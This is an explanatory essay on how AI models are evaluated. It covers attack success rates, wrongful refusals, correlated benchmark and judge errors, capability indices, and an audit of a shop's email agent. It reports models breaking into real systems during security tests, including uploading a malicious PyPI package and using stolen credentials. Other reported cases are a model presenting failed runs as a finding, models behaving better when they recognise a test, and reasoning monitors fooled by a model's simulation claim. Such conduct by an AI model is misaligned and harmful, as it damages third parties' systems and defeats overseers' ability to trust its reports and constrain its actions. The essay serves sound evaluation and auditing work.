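A company that tests against stronger attackers and reports results after 200 tries will publish worse numbers than one that reports a single score against known attacks. Ranking models by these figures would penalise the company that tested more thoroughly. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) also uses AgentDojo, but scores on a shared benchmark are only fairly comparable if the models are tested with the same safeguards and system prompts.

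### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In red-teaming by Ganguli and colleagues, the model that attackers found hardest to break generated 16 replies at a time and offered only the two least harmful. The researchers thought it resisted attacks largely by being evasive. Evaluators therefore also need to measure the wrongful refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

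The most useful harmless requests for testing resemble harmful ones, because a model that answers questions about cake recipes may still refuse to explain how to store a dangerous chemical safely. One of Anthropic's system cards includes separate tests for difficult harmful and harmless requests. The 2025 competition offered prizes for wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks, and Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for people who found the most distinct examples.

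Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines both measures in a Safety Index, a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals. The company runs open-weight models without safety filters, because an attacker could do the same, but tests closed models through their developers' services. The index therefore compares what an attacker could get from each model, rather than the models alone.

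The weights in a combined score can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 95% and answers 98%. If refusals count for two-thirds of the score, B wins by 96 to 89. If they count for nine-tenths, A wins by 96.1 to 95.3. A company buying a model for customer service will probably prefer B, and a regulator worried about biological weapons may prefer A, but both need to see the two rates separately.

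The balance is especially hard in computer security, where defenders and criminals use the same tools. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli note in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that most people who ask models for security help are defenders. If 20 of 1,000 such requests are malicious, a model that refuses 10% of the others refuses 98 legitimate requests. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced forbidden replies 44% of the time, while the two best closed models stayed under 1%. These rates don't measure how often the closed models refuse legitimate requests.

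A model can give fewer harmful replies without wrongly refusing more harmless requests. xAI reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt included the refusal policy, and that reasoning about the policy also made its refusals more precise.

### What an attack proves

A successful attack proves that at least one input can make the model break a rule under the tested conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". One confirmed example can refute a developer's claim that a model never reveals customers' records, without a success rate. Someone should still check the output by hand, because a judge can wrongly count a failed attack as a success. An attack that worked once may also fail when repeated, as many did when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

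An insult and working instructions for a weapon count equally in an attack success rate, so the rate doesn't measure how much harm each successful attack could cause. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade attacks that get past a model's safeguards. The grades would reflect how much the attack adds to what the attacker can do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

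Red-teaming can also measure the cost of an attack, which is easier to relate to real attackers than a success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The methods FAR.AI tried did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but other methods might.

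Failing to find harmful behaviour is weaker evidence than finding it, because a red team can't test every possible input. The team may have lacked time, skill or the right idea, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. A failed search also doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, since a safeguard may be hiding it. If none of their test questions produces a harmful reply, Perez and colleagues therefore treat this as evidence of low risk only for similar questions.

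How much failed attacks show about a model's robustness depends heavily on where the attacks came from. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks sampled from those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks sampled from those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If a new model withstands attacks like the Qwen3 VL ones, an auditor can conclude only that it is probably not among the weakest. Attacks that have recently broken the most resistant models are a much harder test.

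## How the six methods share errors

Evaluations that share errors can all rank the worse model higher. A model could beat its competitor on GPQA, HLE, SWE-bench, an arena and a judged benchmark, and also have a lower attack success rate, without being the better model.

If two evaluations each pick the better of two models 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right 94% of the time. If the second evaluation instead repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 12% of the time. When they agree, they are then right only 86% of the time, which isn't much better than the 80% from a single evaluation.

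### What correlated measurements are worth

The same thing happens when an evaluator averages several measurements. Suppose each of k measurements has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains k terms of s² and k(k − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the mean = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

If k measurements each have error variance s², the variance of their average is s²/k when the errors are independent. When every pair of errors has correlation r, the k measurements are worth only k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Six measurements with r = 0.5 are worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7. A seventh of the same kind raises this only to 1.75, and adding more can never bring the total above two. One extra measurement with independent errors, properly weighted, would raise 1.7 to 2.7. An auditor with money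 for one more test should look for one that goes wrong in different ways from the others.

The formula is only a rough guide here, because an exam score and an attack success rate don't measure the same thing. The formula also requires the correlation between errors, which is harder to find than the correlation between scores.

### Where the errors come from

| Shared cause | Results it affects | Usual direction |
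|---|---|---|
| Model judges | HLE, judged benchmarks, most automated red-teaming | Lenient grading raises exam scores and attack success rates |
| Judges tuned to match arena votes | Arena ratings, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | Up for models whose style voters like |
| Wording and harness | Every score | Down for models the set-up doesn't suit, up for models with hand-picked prompts |
| Public tasks in training data | Exams, SWE-bench, arena prompts, known attacks | Scores up, attack success rates down |
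| Choice of results to publish | Every score | Up for the company that chooses |

A lenient judge can make one model look both more capable and less safe. It accepts slightly wrong answers as correct on HLE, and it counts vague, useless replies as successful attacks in red-teaming. Judges also affect indices that combine benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, three evaluations that a language model wholly or partly grades make up 30% of version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index. One of them is HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions.

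Developers of benchmarks scored by model judges checked them against arena votes, so a model that wins votes with long, confident answers will tend to do well with the judge too. High scores on both are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Evaluators often run many benchmarks through one harness, so benchmarks can share errors from wording. If the harness parses a model's formatting incorrectly, that model loses points on all the benchmarks run through it. These errors would be nearly independent if every benchmark had its own prompts and software. A developer who tries several prompts and keeps the best one also raises its own scores.

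Public tasks and attacks can make a model look better than it is. Public tasks raise scores most for models trained after the tasks appeared. In red-teaming, a developer that trains a model to refuse published attacks lowers its attack success rate without necessarily making it resist new ones.

Selective publication can make a model look better than an equally good competitor. Suppose a company compares two such models on 20 benchmarks, and the gap on each varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The company's model will lead on about ten. If the company publishes only its ten best results, they will show an average lead of about 2.3 points. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* mentions that Google released Gemini 3 with a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. One of two equal models would need about 38 benchmarks to get nineteen wins,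 so luck and selection probably don't explain the whole table. But a reader can't judge such a table without knowing how many benchmarks the company ran.

Training on public tasks, tuning prompts and choosing results all favour the company that does them, so their effects add up instead of cancelling.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. It used answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. When two models missed the same four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

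Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

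Wrong answer keys could partly explain why strong models appear to share more mistakes. Suppose 3 questions in 100 have a wrong key, and every model gives the true answer to them and is marked wrong. Two strong models also both miss 3 other questions, where each picks one of three wrong options at random. On average they pick the same option on 1 of those, so they agree on 4 of their 6 misses, or 67%. Two weak models that both miss 30 questions, including the 3 faulty ones, would agree on 3 plus 9, or 40%. The strong models would agree on a larger share of their misses even if the real mistakes in both pairs were unrelated.

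*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested missed the same 160 of the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and that at least 36 of them chose the same wrong option on seven questions. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement. But wrong answer keys could fully explain Kim and colleagues' averages only if they accounted for 40% of the shared misses on one set and about a third on the other. That seems too many, so at least some of the shared mistakes are probably real.

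*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and concludes that the group "knows" the answers, but 15 random guessers would do about as well on questions with four options.

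#### What this does to judges

Shared mistakes matter most when a judge has no answer key, because it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 55 of the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions. Suppose also that the judge passes only answers that match its own. If the two give the same wrong answer to 5 of the 15, the judge passes 55 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and the total of 60 matches the model's true score. If they give the same wrong answer to 9, as Kim and colleagues' 60% would suggest, the judge passes 64.

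When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, models weaker than that one scored too high, especially those from the same company. Stronger models scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Both errors make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 41% against 51%.

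Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Goel and colleagues measure similarity with a version of Cohen's kappa in which chance agreement depends on the models' accuracy.

Two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65% of them. They would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on a little over 1%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.65)/0.35, or about 0.3. Goel and colleagues' full measure also takes into account the probabilities that the models give to each option.

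Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. All nine judges are open models that are now old, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in current ones. But Goel and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself.

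### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety benchmark can rank models much as an exam does because both mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 26 chat models. The paper combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (71%). It then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

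| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by a judge | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Expert questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preferences | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

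Ren and colleagues included GPQA because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, and the arena and MT-Bench because developers use them to measure alignment with human preferences. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and MT-Bench correlated with capability at least as strongly.

A company could therefore raise several of these "safety" scores just by training a larger model. The improvement may be real, since a model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions. But it isn't separate evidence of safety, and the results for sycophancy suggest that more capable models can behave worse in other ways.

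Whether a score measures something separate from accuracy can depend on its formula. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration. The Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. The kind of calibration error that HLE uses had a correlation of only 0.20.

These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier, which range from very small to fairly large, and a wide range of ability tends to raise correlations. With 26 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.62 is roughly 0.3 to 0.8. An auditor can apply the same method to current models by checking whether a model's safety score is higher than its capability predicts.

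### What one index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common element in many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, HLE and SWE-bench Verified, and 264 models. No model has taken all the tests, so the index has to work out which benchmarks are harder from the models that took several. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies to whole benchmarks the item response formula that Sharma and colleagues used for HLE questions:

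expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models. Epoch AI fits all three together and sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

A two-point lead on the index predicts different score gaps on different benchmarks. For models at 166 and 164, the formula predicts a gap of 4 percentage points on a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.08, and a gap of 10 points if the slope is 0.21. Epoch AI gives these slopes for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, respectively. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals, so equal steps on the scale may not represent equal steps in ability.

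The formula assumes that one ability explains a model's scores and that everything else is noise that is independent across benchmarks. It has no term for an error that several benchmarks share. If a developer trains on many public tasks, the higher scores will raise its models' estimated capability, even if the models are no more capable. Shared errors also make the formula understate the uncertainty. For a model with ten equally informative benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, the true uncertainty would be almost twice what the formula gives.

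Epoch AI reduces some of these problems. It runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of cherry-picking by developers. It also corrects for known errors in answer keys. An early version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had faults in 43% of its main questions, so Epoch counts a score of 40% as 40/57, or 70%. But Epoch also takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, which favours models tested in more ways.

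#### How GPT-6 Astra leads and trails

According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. Astra's mathematics index was a record 170, but its software engineering index was 164, below Fable 5.1's 167.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a model's capability in a domain only from its scores in that domain, but keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index. On a typical software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, the formula would predict 55% for Fable 5.1 and 48% for Astra. On an equally difficult mathematics benchmark, it would predict 62% for Astra. The general index fits one capability to all of a model's results, so Astra's strong mathematics can outweigh its weaker software engineering. A different mix of benchmarks could put Fable 5.1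 first.

The difference between the companies' models is probably not chance. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software engineering than their scores on a general index would predict. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless describes its model as state-of-the-art in software engineering. The model could lead on the benchmarks OpenAI chose and still trail on Epoch AI's set, so a buyer should ask which benchmarks such a claim covers.

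Artificial Analysis instead chooses its index's weights by hand, giving a quarter each to office work, coding, science and general tests. These weights can raise a model's score for behaviour that a reader wouldn't call intelligence. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on its knowledge benchmark, the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly. Under the version 5.0 weights, that fall alone adds two points to the index. A user who needs reliable answers may value the fall highly, but it mostly reflects fewer wrong answers rather than more knowledge.

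A high index also doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them had the highest ECI scores.

### General ability or a shared error

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. This agreement is useful evidence about a model if general ability causes it, but misleading if a shared error does.

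The correlation between two benchmarks' scores doesn't show how much of it comes from ability and how much from shared errors. Suppose the variance in scores has three parts: A from ability, B from errors that the benchmarks share, and C from errors peculiar to each. The correlation between the scores is then (A + B)/(A + B + C), and the correlation between the errors is B/(B + C). If A = 0.73, B = 0 and C = 0.27, the scores have a correlation of 0.73 and the errors are uncorrelated. If A = 0.43, B = 0.30 and C = 0.27, the scores have the same correlation, but the errors have a correlation of 0.53.

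This matters most when buyers compare the current leading models. Epoch AI notes that correlations are higher when the data cover many years, because models from different years differ on almost every task. Leading models released in the same month differ much less. If A falls to 0.05 in the second example and the errors stay the same, scores still have a correlation of 0.56, but six-sevenths of what they share is error. Benchmarks can therefore correctly rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one and still all rank the top two models in the wrong order.

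Epoch AI also distinguishes two ways the ability itself could be real. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, while in a "contingent" world, developers train many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Claude models' strength in agent tasks and weakness in mathematics and vision fit the contingent explanation slightly better, though this second pattern in the data was only borderline significant. The distinction matters to an auditor because it affects whether a high score on familiar tasks predicts success on a task that no developer has trained for.

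#### Checks that separate them

An evaluator can look for a shared error by changing its suspected cause and seeing whether the result changes. If the suspected cause is a model judge, people or a program can regrade a sample of answers from each model. If one model's lead shrinks under the new grading, the judge probably favored that model. A second model judge is a weaker check because it may make the same mistakes.

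Comparing a model's scores on public and private items can help show whether it trained on the public ones, but the private items may also be harder. The scores of a model that finished training before the public items appeared can show the difference in difficulty. Suppose this older model scores 60% on the public items and 55% on the private ones, while a new model scores 90% and 75%. Difficulty accounts for about 5 points of the new model's 15-point gap, so the other 10 may come from training on the public items. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by about the same number of points, which is less likely when their scores are far apart.

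The older model is also useful when an evaluator rewords problems or changes the numbers in them, because a drop in its score would suggest that the changes made the problems harder or introduced mistakes.

Each check removes only the error it targets. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index gives 60% of its weight to private test sets, but a language model helps grade at least one of them, so keeping the tasks secret doesn't protect that score from the judge's errors. Evaluators can save effort by changing the grader, the items and the wording together on a small sample. If a model keeps its lead, probably none of these shared errors produced it. Otherwise, the evaluator can change one thing at a time to find the cause.

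As a broader test, Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make general ability look narrower than it is.

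## What an audit based on all six still misses

Suppose an auditor has run all six methods on one model and ruled out the shared errors. The client, an online shop, wants to use the model as an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their records, changes addresses and issues refunds. It would handle 1,000 requests a day. The results in the table are invented but plausible for a strong model of late 2026.

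| Result | What the shop can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An arena rating 15 points above the shop's current model | Arena voters would choose its answers about 52% of the time | Its answers about customers' accounts are correct |
| A judge passes 94% of its replies to 500 old emails | Most replies meet the judge's written requirements | The agent made the changes that its replies describe |
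| 93% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on HLE | It knows a lot of science and can reason to a definite answer | It will follow the shop's refund policy |
| 95% on SWE-bench Verified | It can work through many steps with software tools | It will do as well with the shop's private software, or produce work that people would accept |
| 97% accuracy at sorting 1,000 emails into 12 types, with five solved examples in the prompt | It can sort similar emails with this prompt | It will give the same email the same label every time |
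| No success in 300 attempts to control it through instructions hidden in emails | These attacks probably work less than 1% of the time, if the attempts were independent | Attackers who keep trying new ideas will fail |

These results justify a trial, but not letting the agent change records unsupervised, because none of them measures how often it would change the wrong record. If that happened once in 1,000 requests, it would affect about one customer a day. At that rate, a test on 500 emails would have a 61% chance of containing no such mistake for even a perfect grader to find.

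### Reliability on easy tasks

Most of the shop's requests are easy, so the agent's success depends more on how rarely it makes mistakes than on its peak ability. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested 18 models on tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, for a total of 544.

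The top five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. When a model had to succeed across a whole family of prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model with a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and with independent errors, would get all four prompts in a family right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The measured average looks only slightly worse.

But four answers per family can't explain the lowest result, 80.5%. If each answer has a 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in four answers is at most 16%, however the errors are related, so at least 84% of families would pass. The measure presumably also requires each prompt to succeed on repeated runs, which fits Kelly and colleagues' description of it as consistency across both runs and variants. With four runs of each prompt, a model would need 16 right answers per family, and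 only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families would pass if errors were independent. The average was 85.8%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, about 19 of the 136 for an average top model.

The agent's errors are easier for the shop to manage when they are concentrated in a few kinds of request, because the shop can identify those requests and send them to its staff. If the same number of errors fell at random, staff would have to check everything.

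The benchmark probably exaggerates how often leading models fail at ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that reads emails needs little of it. The differences between models may matter more to the shop. The gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time was 7.6 points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent. If the shop switches to a cheaper model, it should therefore repeat its reliability tests.

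### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

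In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short in Hong's November test.

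One of the October failures would be hard to catch with software tests. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would have sent the report back, even though the program had run and the report had a conclusion.

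Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, and Epoch AI's choice of tasks lowered the scores. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The models also did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. A change of address is clearly defined, so the shop's agent might do much better than 65% on such requests. A complaint that involves two orders, a missing parcel and a policy exception is more like the tasks the models failed.

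The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Many of the projects involve video, architecture or 3D design, so the rate is a poor predictor of how well an agent would handle email. Epoch AI points out that even a high score on such benchmarks wouldn't show that an agent can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee at the shop also has to notice when a request is missing something and decide whom to ask.

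### When a model recognises the test

Test recognition is when a model infers, rightly or wrongly, that it is being evaluated. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did this. It is still common. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so recognition weakens good results as evidence more than bad ones. Suppose 20% of the models the shop might buy are careless and would misuse customer records. Careless models fail a test 90% of the time when they don't recognise it, and careful models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model would misuse records from 20% to 2.4%. If careless models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, they fail only 45% of the time,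 and a pass lowers the chance only to 12%. If they always recognise the test, the chance stays at 20% after a pass. In any of these cases, a failure would show that the model will misuse records under at least some conditions.

The launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI based the test on an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be more careful, or it may have recognised the test more often. Apollo Research's 41.1% figure doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure how often Astra recognised this particular test or whether recognition changed what it did.

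Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The card also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how its work will be graded or rewarded. Evaluators can count such passages, but they will miss any awareness of grading or reward that the model doesn't write down.

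An auditor can look for an effect of recognizing a test by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model breaks the rules equally often in both, recognition probably isn't the reason for a good score. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the easiest. Editing one scenario to make it more or less realistic is a better check, and researchers at Anthropic did this after several of their tests went wrong.

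### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

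Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had found a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the fictional target had a similar name. An internal research model decided that it was working on a copy of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally making its task impossible, but a fault in the harness prevented it from ending the session, and it then broke into a machine unrelated to the test.

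Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the cases in July. The company then thought they were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have treated what Claude wrote as proof of what Claude believed.

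The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing the evidence it saw. Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, because it usually kept attacking when the researchers reran it from the same point.

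Forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that the company was real. The model took some action against the real company's system in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% after researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%, with most of those actions limited to reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The shop should state plainly which records the agent may change. It should also enforce those limits in its database software, because clear evidence didn't stop Mythos 5.

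#### Belief in a simulation can make behaviour worse

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the problem, with a task that the model could solve only by leaving its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake.

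This complicates the rule that recognising a test mainly makes a model's good results less reliable. The models were right that the situation was fake, so the 31% and 33% may overstate how often they would behave badly on real systems. Anthropic also cautions that the program running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and that nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in ordinary use.

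But the four incidents show that a model can also be wrong about this. Real customer databases contain many entries that look fake, such as placeholder names, old test accounts and addresses on "Example Street". If an agent concludes from a few of these that the whole database is a simulation, it may treat real customers' records carelessly. The shop can test for this by adding some odd-looking entries to a copy of its database and checking whether the agent becomes less careful with the others.

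Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

The shop wants an agent that handles customer records safely, and none of the six results measures that directly. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks suggests that a published benchmark that does would be hard to find. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept those that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

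Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison a buyer would most like to see. Just over half of the papers offered evidence of validity, but it could be thin, since the reviewers counted as evidence an argument from a benchmark's makers that their design better captured what users want.

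The reviewers' judgments were somewhat uncertain. Two people separately reviewed 46 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. The review also predates most of the agent benchmarks that companies now quote. It is good evidence that weak validity was widespread, but the percentages could differ for newer tests.

Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining what is to be measured and, if it has several parts, measuring each one separately. For the shop, safe handling might mean that the agent finds the right record, changes only what the customer asked for, and reveals nothing about other customers. An agent that does these 99.9%, 99% and 90% of the time averages 96%, which sounds good even though the agent leaks private information in one case out of ten. The shop should not accept that leak rate, though it might accept the other two error rates.

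A company that has used several models can also check predictive validity, meaning how well a score predicts later performance. If the models that a model judge scored higher didn't cause fewer complaints, the company has little reason to choose its next model by that score. The check is weak with only three or four past models, but it compares the score directly with the outcome the company cares about.

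### What auditors can add

Repeated runs find requests that the agent handles correctly only some of the time. The auditor could take 100 common requests, run each ten times, and inspect the database after every run. A request that fails 20% of the time has a 59% chance of failing at least once in four runs and an 89% chance in ten. The auditor can then look for what the failing requests have in common. More runs won't make up for a poor choice of requests, so the set should also include rare and awkward ones.

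**Private tasks** can come from the shop's old requests, with personal details replaced, because its staff already know how each one should have ended. The auditor should add some requests that have no permitted solution, such as one from a customer who demands a refund that policy forbids and won't accept a refusal. Anthropic's tests lacked such tasks. Old requests contain few examples of new fraud, so they can't replace a red team.

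**Deployment records** reveal failures too rare to show up reliably in a test of practical size. If the agent sends one customer's details to another once in 10,000 requests, a test with 300 runs has a 3% chance of containing the mistake. At 1,000 requests a day, the mistake will happen about once every ten days. The shop can limit the harm by having staff approve the agent's proposed changes at first. Because the requests come from real customers, the agent is also less likely to think it is being tested, although it might still behave differently when it knows that someone will approve its work.

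The records help only if someone finds the failures in them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. It then searched 481 million, and a first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The company also tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. These monitors would have missed the attack by Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The shop should compare its records from before and after each action instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

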